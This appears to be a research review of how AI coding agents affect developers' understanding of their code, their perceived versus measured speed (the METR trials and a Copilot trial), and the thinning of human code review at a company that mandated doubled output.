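The agent users finished faster than the chatbot users, and their pages met more of the requirements. All the students then answered 12 questions about their own code with the files closed. The agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower, conventionally a large effect. Averaged across the four question types, their score was about 67%, compared with about 84% for the chatbot users.

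| What the question asked | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| Which names and elements appear in your code? | 70.1% | 79.3% |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59.3% | 96.0% |
| What is this part of your code for? | 63.0% | 86.0% |
| What would happen if this part changed? | 74.1% | 75.0% |

Guessing would score 50% on the second question, so the agent users barely recognised the code they had just submitted. That question partly tests memory, and people naturally remember what they typed. The third question matters more for oversight, because someone who cannot say what code is for will struggle to notice that it does the wrong thing. The two groups did equally well on the fourth question. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the page behaved without knowing the code.

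They then gave everyone 20 minutes to add three features, including a reset button and a new way to win, with only the chatbot to help. The agent users scored slightly higher on average, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. A statistical model suggests that two effects largely offset each other. The agent users began with better code, which raised their scores by about 18 percentage points, but they understood it less, which lowered their scores by about 20. These estimates are less certain than the main comparison because the researchers randomly assigned the tools but not the level of understanding.

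Students who engaged more with the agent's edits understood more. The seven who at some point accepted edits file by file averaged 78% on the questions, compared with 62% for the six who at some point let edits through by sending the next request. Both groups were tiny, and the first had more background knowledge, but the pattern held after controlling for it. Even the first group scored below the average chatbot user, so reading an agent's edits may not replace writing the code.

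The agent users rated their own understanding lower than the chatbot users rated theirs, and across both groups these ratings tended to match the test scores. The agent users still preferred the agent. One student rarely reviewed its changes despite expecting this to be "detrimental in the long run". This is the kind of overtrust described earlier, where a person relies on the work without fully believing in it.

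The students had no reason to maintain the page after the session, and only 16% had expected to extend it. A professional who must maintain the code has a stronger motive to understand it. But the page was small, and an agent's changes to a large product would be harder to understand.

A trial by Shen and Tamkin, also from 2026, studied developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that using AI in the trial weakened developers' grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, without making them significantly faster on average. Balepur and colleagues did find a speed gain, possibly because their agent wrote nearly all the code. Shen and Tamkin tested skills developers could use in other work, while Balepur and colleagues tested knowledge of the code just produced. A developer can lose either without the other, but losing both is worse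 for oversight, because background knowledge predicted how well Balepur and colleagues' agent users understood their code.

### Asking developers to explain their work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, similar to the oral examination of a thesis. It would test understanding directly at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, where agents now write most of the code. They cite Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote in 2026 that he barely looked at raw code any more.

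Independent auditors working inside the company would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to a training method, and study it without telling the team. They would then call the people responsible to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes at short notice. The team could use software to find and display the work but not to answer the auditors' questions. For every important part, at least one person would have to explain the design, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because no one in the field knows.

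The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team had closed the gap. After repeated failures, the unit would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no discipline, so they would have less reason to bluff.

The company would not need to audit every project. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75^17). If only one in 20 would fail, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance.

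A fictional example in the paper shows what such a meeting might catch. A team has built a system, about 70% of it agent-written, that runs many training experiments and automatically promotes the best result for other teams to use. Colleagues have reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. The team leader explains the design well and says that the system leaves out any experiment that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where, a team member opens the code and finds that it instead gives those experiments the median score of the completed ones. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one, and nobody in the room knows whether that has happened.

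Nobody has tried these audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the auditors' initial training. That is far too much for an ordinary software team. It is also unknown whether two auditors would grade the same answers alike. The prospect of an audit might improve checking. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. If that holds for coding agents, it is more encouraging than the earlier finding that training and instructions do not prevent the bias.

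### Plans and validation as a substitute for reading

Many experienced developers would say that the number of lines they read is a poor measure of how carefully they check agent-written code, because they decide the design, have the agent follow it, and check that the result works. Huang and colleagues found that experienced developers rarely hand over a task and accept whatever comes back. They plan with the agent, steer it and edit its output. The finding comes from field observations and a survey, which Dhanorkar and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both cite.

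In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, most often because it had misunderstood the task. In Balepur and colleagues' study, agent users hardly recognised their code but could predict the effect of a change as well as chatbot users could. If that result is sound, a person can know how software behaves without knowing how it is written, and validation relies on knowing how it behaves.

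Agents do not always keep to a plan. One interviewee said that agents sometimes followed instructions and sometimes went off "on a tangent". Another had learned not to leave an agent alone on a long project, because it would make an important technical decision in one part and a different one elsewhere hours later. Someone who judges the work by the plan would miss both problems. Validation can also miss defects, as in the fictional audit, where all the tests passed even though an unfinished experiment could beat a finished one.

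Survey respondents who let agents work more independently tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. The 65 respondents who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers.

Respondents who inspected the diff, however, were less likely to approve destructive commands, changes to production settings or access to sensitive data without checking them. Wu and colleagues think that a diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check, although cautious people may simply be the ones who inspect diffs. The experienced developers' case depends on how many defects get past developers who plan and validate compared with those who read every line, and none of these studies makes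 that comparison.

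## The METR trials: how much faster developers feel and how much faster they are

Checking agents' work less thoroughly might be justified if agents save a great deal of time. Developers generally believe that they do, but few studies have compared that belief with measured times. The best-known comparison comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In its early 2025 trial, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI, but believed afterwards that it had saved them time. The perception gap is the difference between how much time developers think AI saved them and its measured effect.

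### How the early-2025 trial worked

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large public projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, the developers had contributed to their projects for five years, and the projects were about ten years old and 1.1 million lines long.

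Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether to allow AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Otherwise, they had to work without generative AI. They completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of these tasks, so the trial tested a mixture of agents, chat and automatic code completion.

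Earlier studies counted lines of code or pull requests, which AI can increase without anyone getting more done, for example by writing wordier code. The METR researchers avoided this problem by having developers define their tasks before the coin toss, then comparing the hours spent on them. Developers logged their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

The researchers estimated the effect of AI with this equation:

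log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, F is the developer's own forecast of the time needed without AI, and ε is the unexplained variation. Including F adjusts for differences in task difficulty. The percentage change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so a 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.17. Without this adjustment, the raw averages show a 34% increase, partly because the tasks randomly assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder (a forecast of 116 minutes without AI, against 106 for the other tasks).

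### The 43-point gap and the 39-point gap

The table shows what each group expected or believed, what the researchers measured, and what each figure would mean for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | A 100-minute task takes |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 minutes |
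| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief after the study | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

Accounts of the trial give different sizes for the gap because they compare different things. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) uses the 43 percentage points between the developers' forecast and the measured result (24 + 19), which shows how far off their expectations were. The perception gap proper is the 39 points between what the developers believed afterwards and the measured result (20 + 19), which METR has since rounded to 40. It shows how little their expectations changed after many hours of using the tools.

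The confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. Even at 2%, the developers' belief that AI had sped them up would have been off by 22 percentage points. So it is much more certain that these developers overestimated the benefit than that AI slowed them by a fifth.

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI. The more time they expected AI to save, the smaller the slowdown was, and it disappeared on tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least a third. But they wrongly expected AI to save time on the other tasks too.

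The figure for what developers believed is the weakest of the three, because it rests on one overall estimate from each developer, given in an exit interview between one day and about six weeks after their last task. Asking after every task might have produced a smaller or larger gap.

The outside experts made less accurate forecasts than the developers, even though the researchers had described the study to them in detail and offered to pay them more for accuracy. So overestimating AI's benefits was not limited to people who had enjoyed using the tools.

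### Why AI may have slowed these developers

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations, using screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. The trial was too small to test each explanation properly, so these findings are suggestive at best.

One of the five factors is the developers' optimism about AI. They were free to work without it, so anyone who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. The researchers suggest that developers kept using AI on tasks where it didn't help because they thought it did.

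Three more factors concern the setting. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complicated, and much of the important knowledge about them was unwritten. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case in the data, which the model had no information about. AI slowed the developers more on the kinds of task they knew best, and several described it as helpful with unfamiliar ones. One said that a first attempt at using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when code is committed) would have taken three hours longer without AI.

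The last of the five is unreliable output. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and one spent at least an hour on an AI attempt before discarding it and doing the task by hand. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

Lobentanzer concludes from the trial that the developers lost more time to reviewing, debugging and integrating AI-generated code than they saved by not writing it. That is plausible, but the recordings only partly support it. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks where AI was allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Nine per cent of 119 minutes is about 11 minutes, which is less than the 19 minutes lost, and the gap is wider if AI saved any time. Developers also spent time writing prompts, and their screens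 were idle for a somewhat larger share of the time.

The researchers found evidence against some simpler explanations for the slowdown. An unfamiliar editor is an unlikely cause, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it. Developers rarely used AI when they were not supposed to (three cases in 54 recordings). Errors in the developers' time logs did not explain the slowdown either, since the logs showed a 24% slowdown and recording lengths for the same tasks showed 25%.

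Two developers are too few to show whether experience with Cursor makes people faster with AI. The one developer who initially reported more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, which suggested that the others needed more practice. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had also had over 100 hours of experience, much more than they had reported. This developer had been slower with AI, and including them cuts the estimated gain for experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero.

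It is also unclear whether developers did more work on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast task time, though this difference could be due to chance. If the extra code was useful, the slowdown overstates how much productivity they lost. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed less than those who did not.

The developers did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers warned against extending the result to other kinds of developer, to smaller or newer projects, or to later models. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant accepted having been slower at the time but found a slowdown with the newer models "much much harder to believe". That may well be right, but it is also a developer's impression of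 their own speed.

According to the same post, the participant kept some important or daunting tasks out of the study for fear of having to do them without AI, a problem that later became much worse.

### The late-2025 trial and why METR distrusts it

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, as agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among these developers. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. As in the first trial, developers described each task before learning whether they could use AI for it.

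| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include no effect. The 19% slowdown is an average for all 16 original developers, while the 18% speedup covers only the ten who came back, so the two figures don't show how much the same people changed. Those ten were also the ones still willing to do half of their study tasks without AI.

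METR considers the results unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. The trial therefore missed people who expect the most from AI, and perhaps gain the most, so it probably underestimates the speed-up.

Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Holding back such tasks also lowers the estimated speedup, because it removes the cases in which AI saves the most time. The effect could be large, since a few such tasks would account for many saved hours.

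Pay fell from $150 to $50 an hour, which makes the study easier to turn down, particularly for developers who find working without AI tedious. The pay cut therefore probably adds to the same bias. It may also have changed the mix of developers in other ways, and the direction of those effects is unknown.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mainly abandoned the long ones, the completed tasks without AI would be shorter on average than the full set, which would again make AI seem less useful than it is.

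Several developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Logging the whole period would count the same hour twice and make AI look slower. Logging only the minutes spent on the prompt, and forgetting the interruptions to answer questions or look at results, would make it look faster. Double counting seems more likely to matter, but this is the least certain of the effects.

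Developers also said that the quality of their finished work sometimes differed depending on whether they had used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation it included. Extra tests would lengthen the AI tasks and sloppier code would shorten them, so the overall effect on task times is unclear.

METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower limit on the real speed-up, and that developers in early 2026 were likely getting a larger one than a year before, though it calls its data very weak evidence for how much larger. That seems right. The trial makes it hard to cite the 19% slowdown as a description of current tools, but it does not provide a reliable figure to replace it. METR also did not publish the average speed-up that participants felt, so the 39-point perception gap cannot be updated for the newer tools.

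### What developers say about speed and value

Surveys are much cheaper than trials and do not require anyone to give up AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026 and published the results that May. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. When asked how much more valuable their work was with AI, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question.

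Gains in speed and value can differ because people choose different work when some of it becomes faster to do. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build a data dashboard in one hour instead of ten. The task is done ten times faster, but if the dashboard is no more useful than whatever else the developer would have done in that hour, the gain in value is zero. METR therefore included a question about how long it would have taken to deliver *equally valuable* work without AI.

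Much of a developer's work also involves more than writing code. METR (2026) analyses how much more research value a researcher creates by producing eight times as much code, using a standard economic model in which value depends on both code and other work:

V = K^a × N^(1−a)

Here V is the value produced, K is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work (such as thinking, experiments and writing), and a is the weight of code. If a were one third, eight times as much code with the same amount of other work would only double the value, because 8^(1/3) = 2. One third is only an illustration, and different assumptions about how far code can replace the other work would change the answer.

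The survey's numbers are all self-reported, and METR gives reasons to doubt the larger ones. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Seven respondents claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. METR could examine public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the perception gap, or they may have overreacted to it. Their work may also have given AI less room to help.

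Respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. The first trial was under way then, and its participants believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, equivalent to working 1.25 times as fast. The two groups and questions differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But a survey from that period would have looked consistent with what the trial's developers believed, even though they had been slower with AI.

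METR also tried to estimate speed without asking anyone to give up AI, using 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions that seven of its staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR divided this by the time the staff member had spent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain. In most of the 34 cases where people also estimated how long the work would take without AI, the model's estimate was longer. The transcripts also leave out work that people do without AI. In METR's example, someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings has an overall gain of only 2.5 times. People also use agents for things they would otherwise skip, and for one staff member, such work made up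 about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample of pull requests.

Several staff members estimated their own gains for a few days, and every estimate was below the figure calculated from the transcripts. They may not have underestimated their gains, because the calculation tends to overstate them.

The person with the largest gain ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suggests that trials where people work on one task at a time may therefore miss some of AI's benefit. Running several agents also divides the developer's attention, which encourages the complacency described earlier.

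### A trial in which developers felt too little

Developers do not always overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed. In May and June 2022, they hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and randomly gave 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple JavaScript web server that passed 12 automated tests, which they could see, and they earned more money for finishing faster.

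Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took (confidence interval 21% to 89%). But participants estimated that Copilot had raised, or would have raised, their productivity by only 35%.

The 35% and 56% figures are only roughly comparable. The 35% is an average that includes the group without Copilot, who had seen only a one-minute demonstration and were guessing. It is also a gain in productivity, while the 56% is a cut in time. Someone who finishes in 71 minutes instead of 161 works about 2.3 times as fast, which is a productivity gain of roughly 126%. A 35% gain in productivity corresponds to 26% less time. Whether the answers are read as productivity gains or as time saved, they fall short of the measured gain.

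Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the companies behind Copilot, and the task was short and self-contained, so the result is no guide to work on large, established software. A later company trial, *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), found a smaller gain: developers were about 21% faster with AI. The Copilot trial is relevant here because its participants missed a large gain, just as the METR developers missed a loss.

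People may estimate a moderate gain whatever the actual effect, which would explain both results. In one trial, they estimated that AI reduced their time by 20%, but the measured time rose by 19%. In the other, they estimated a 35% gain in productivity, or 26% less time, but the measured reduction was 56%. Two trials with different tools, people and questions are too few to establish this explanation. If it is right, a developer's sense of speed is weak evidence of whether AI helped on a particular project.

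Lobentanzer describes a similar result in a study of 252 doctors who used AI tools to write their notes. Of the doctors, 86.5% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but when the researchers measured it, these doctors were no more likely to have saved time than the others.

Overestimating may still be more common in software work. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. Findings based on opinions or general impressions were largely positive, while objective measurements and statistical tests produced considerably more neutral and negative results. Part of the difference may come from how surveys word their questions. Wittig and colleagues point out that someone who disagrees with a statement like "My productivity is improved" might mean that AI made no difference or that it made things worse.

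Direct comparisons are rare because a study has to ask people how much time they saved and also measure it. In its 2026 survey report, METR said its own early-2025 trial was the only field experiment it knew of that had done both with the same people and the same measure. The Copilot trial also did both, but with a set exercise instead of the developers' normal work.

### Why a wrong sense of speed matters for checking

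Developers learn how far to trust an agent partly by noticing how much trouble its mistakes cause, and if they don't notice, they have little reason to check its work more. In the early-2025 trial, developers spent part of their time reviewing and repairing AI output, yet still believed they had saved a fifth of their time overall. Becker and colleagues did not ask them to estimate repair time separately, so it is unclear whether this was the time they overlooked. They may easily have done so, since fixing an agent's code feels much like any other programming.

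Developers may also judge time by effort, so easier work may seem shorter. One developer said that work with AI "felt like less effort", and another had not really thought about some of the problems. Not all agreed, but 69% of the participants kept using Cursor after the study, so many probably got some benefit from it that the time measurements did not capture. Easier work may also leave developers with a weaker grasp of the code, as with the students who barely recognised pages an agent had written for them.

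In the earlier example of a half-hour check, a missed defect adds ten hours of work. If the developer blames the agent for only four of those hours and thinks of the rest as ordinary work, a 10% risk of such a defect seems to add 0.4 hours on average instead of one, so the check no longer looks worthwhile.

The early-2025 trial counted work only until the code was ready to merge, so it left out any hours later spent on hidden defects. This probably had little effect on its result, because most participants read every line and the projects had strict reviewers. But a developer who merged an agent's work unread would look faster by this method, and so would a team that measured its speed by counting merged pull requests.

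## A company that told its engineers to double their output

In June 2025 a software company's chief technology officer emailed its engineers to say that AI should help them double their productivity within twelve months. The official measure would be merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happened next.

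The company, which the researchers agreed not to name, has several hundred engineers and sells an online customer-support platform to other businesses. It paid for Cursor and Claude Code, set no usage limits and encouraged engineers to experiment. These are unusually good conditions for an AI rollout, so He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on what companies can expect. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

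The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Logs from the two tools show who used AI each month and how heavily, so the study did not depend on developers' own sense of their speed, which misled participants in METR's first trial. By April 2026, the tenth month after the announcement, active developers opened an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

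### Separating AI's effect from everything else

Comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would be misleading, because the early adopters were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had the tools. Comparing the whole company before and after the announcement would mix the effect of AI with the effects of anything else that changed in the same period.

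He and colleagues instead used a staggered difference-in-differences design. It measures how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then removes the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting with AI, a factor of 1.5, while those coworkers go from 20 to 24, a factor of 1.2. The coworkers' increase represents whatever affected everybody, such as a busy season or pressure from the target. The effect of AI is then to multiply output by 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25.

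The design is called staggered because developers started using AI in different months. The researchers aligned each developer's record to their first month of AI use. They analysed the 564 developers with at least three active months. According to the logs, 451 of them used AI at some point and 113 never did.

The method assumes that without AI, the adopters' output would have changed the same way as their colleagues'. Output was flat in the months before developers first used AI, which supports this. The assumption would still fail if eager developers also changed other habits, such as working longer hours, in the month they started using AI.

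### Why the gain is 2.09 times or 1.46 times

| What the figure compares | Gain by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per engineer, counting months with none | 2.31 times |
| Pull requests opened per active developer | 2.09 times |
| The same developer before and after AI, allowing for one company-wide shift after the mandate | 1.72 times |
| The same developer before and after AI, allowing for company-wide changes in every month | 1.46 times |

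The first two figures compare company averages, so they include everything that raised output during the period. The first is the company's own measure, and by it the company passed its target. The third figure follows individual developers, but it makes only one adjustment for company-wide change. If everyone's output kept climbing in early 2026 for reasons other than AI, much of that climb would count as an effect of AI. The fourth figure adjusts for each month separately, so it counts only the part of a developer's gain that exceeds colleagues' gains in the same month. He and colleagues prefer the fourth figure because it is more cautious.

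That estimate may be too low, because 36 of the 113 developers who never appear in the tool logs had opened at least one pull request that the company had labelled as made by AI, so the comparison group was using some AI too. The true gain may also be smaller. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18% over all months of AI use, compared with about 22% for the closest equivalent from the preferred method. Neither of those two results is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers reasonably argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time, but the size of the effect is still less certain than its direction.

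Within the 1.46 times, about 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. Higher output may explain part of that build-up, since developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written code. The researchers also could not separate the effect of practice from that of better models. When they treated August 2025, a month without a model release, as a release month, they found as large a jump as for the real releases.

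The gain depended heavily on the age of the code. Developers opened about 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the increase was 12%, which could be due to chance. This fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, which also involved large, mature projects.

### Whether the extra pull requests were real work

He and colleagues found little sign that developers were raising their numbers without doing more work, for example by splitting one change into several, though a public target gives them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers did not raise the count with routine upkeep either. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes, compared with 1.8 times as many overall.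 Pull requests for documentation, tests and similar upkeep grew at about the overall rate.

The timing is also evidence against padding. If developers had been reacting to the email, output should have risen across the company soon afterwards, but it changed by only about 10% at that date. Most of the growth came after each person started using AI.

Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. Longer hours may have had a larger effect at other companies. Multitudes, a firm that sells tools for tracking engineering work, studied more than 500 developers, according to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*. It found 27.2% more merged pull requests and 19.6% more code saved out of hours. Its chief executive attributes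 the extra hours partly to pressure from employers, although the report does not prove that AI caused either change.

These checks make deliberate splitting unlikely, but they are weaker evidence of whether the added code was useful. Some of the extra lines may be wordier code, because the number of files per pull request did not rise. The researchers had no access to the company's issue tracker or release records, so they could not see what the work achieved. The checks also cover only the people writing the code, and developers could reach the same target with full-sized, useful-looking pull requests that nobody had read properly.

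### How review changed

The company's engineers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many to review. By the end of that period, the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as made by AI.

| Share of pull requests with | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
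| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A silent approval only | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that received a silent approval, meaning a human approval with no written comment, hardly changed. But there were far more pull requests, so the number of silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. So reviewers seem to have handled nearly all of the extra load by approving without comment, and the company handled the rest by letting pull requests through without human review.

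Pull requests with no human review increased more in number than as a share of the total. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 39 had a human review with comments, 50 had a silent approval and 11 had no human review. By the end, that 100 had grown to about 310. Applying the final percentages gives roughly 65 with comments, 146 with a silent approval and 99 with no human review. Reviewers were commenting on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review had grown about ninefold.

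A reviewer can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, and it is impossible to tell from the records how often this happened. But the pull requests were getting larger, and a reviewer with twice as many to read has less time for each unless they give up other work.

When people did review AI-made code, they seem to have paid attention to it. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. AI-labeled ones drew about 9% more human comments after the mandate and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to decision. They went through no more rounds of revision, which the researchers take as a sign of engaged reviewers rather than worse code.

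That extra time became a bottleneck. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with a commented review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Waiting times across all merged pull requests recovered in early 2026 because a growing share skipped this review queue. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

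At this company, both the coverage and the depth of human review fell, whereas in the public AI projects that Bodkin et al. studied, coverage had largely held up while depth declined. He et al. did not test how well the automated reviewers found faults, so it is unknown how much of the lost human checking those reviewers replaced.

### Steady revert rates and the defects they miss

He and colleagues found no jump in the changes developers had to undo or repair. Such a jump would be expected if weaker review had let in many more bad changes. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which they regard as essentially flat. Reverts, which undo earlier changes, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before, and that share did not rise when a developer adopted AI.

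In the week after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. The author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that people were simply busier. The difference between the two increases was well within what chance could produce, whether measured over one week or two.

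This is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse. It is much weaker evidence about hidden defects, because developers can only revert or fix the faults they notice. Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests a month. Fifty are defective, and developers notice and revert 40 of them, a revert rate of 4%. Later the company merges 3,100 a month, of which 8%, or 248, are defective. Developers now notice and revert only half of the defective ones, or 124, so the revert rate is still 4%. Unnoticed defects have risen from 10 a month to 124.

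The test for follow-up fixes is similarly limited. It counts only repairs by the same author in the same repository within two weeks, so it misses a fault that a customer reports after a month or that a colleague fixes. The researchers could not see which files a fix changed, and they have no data on outages or on how hard the code has become to maintain. The company's AI label may also go more often to safer changes, though 90% of pull requests had the label by the end, so there can't have been much selection by then.

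The 2.6-fold rise in bug fixes is harder to interpret. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs, which agents make easier to fix, or repairing new ones that agents had introduced. Without the issue tracker, He and colleagues cannot tell which.

Evidence from other companies is less reassuring. According to Scientific American, Google's DevOps Research and Assessment team surveyed nearly 5,000 technology workers in 2025 and found that greater use of AI was associated with more releases that teams had to roll back or patch. Survey answers are less precise than one company's records, but they come from many more workplaces, most of which probably lack this company's advantages.

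### Shopify, Coinbase and the token leaderboards

Mandates to use AI range from a stated expectation to dismissal for not complying. In a memo that became public in April 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI effectively was "a fundamental expectation". Fortune (2025) reported that performance and peer reviews would include questions about AI use. Search Engine Journal reported that teams would also have to show why AI could not do a job before asking for more resources. He and colleagues note that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

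Some large companies tracked AI use by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies charge for. Amazon aimed for more than 80% of its developers to use AI each week, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon*. Some staff gave agents pointless work to climb an internal ranking called KiroRank. The Miami Herald reported that Amazon closed the ranking in May 2026 and that senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI."

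In Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, an Amazon spokesperson said that employees had built KiroRank as a trial and that the company had never formally approved it. Amazon also said that it does not require teams to use AI or measure employees' performance by their usage, and that it monitors tokens to understand costs. Employees told the Financial Times that managers looked at the numbers anyway. If staff believe that, the official policy may do little to change their behavior.

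A Meta employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that awarded badges such as "Token Legend". Staff used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees, then shuts it down*. Meta said the leaderboard was "meant to be a fun way for people to look at tokens" and closed it because its data had leaked outside the company.

Executives make a serious case for this kind of pressure. Lütke wrote that he had seen employees take on tasks they would not otherwise have attempted and use AI to get "100X the work done". He also called using AI well "an unobvious skill", which implies that people need a push to learn it. Gil Luria, an analyst, told Fortune (2026) that most people will not change how they work without an incentive. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that something was wrong if an engineer earning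 $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens, according to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026). Nvidia's sales depend on heavy AI use, so his view should carry somewhat less weight.

The results at the unnamed company partly support the argument for a push from management. Most of its developers started using Claude Code in the wave after the CTO's email, and their output grew with use. They might have adopted it anyway, since agents were spreading through the industry in the same months. The results don't support using token counts to measure output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

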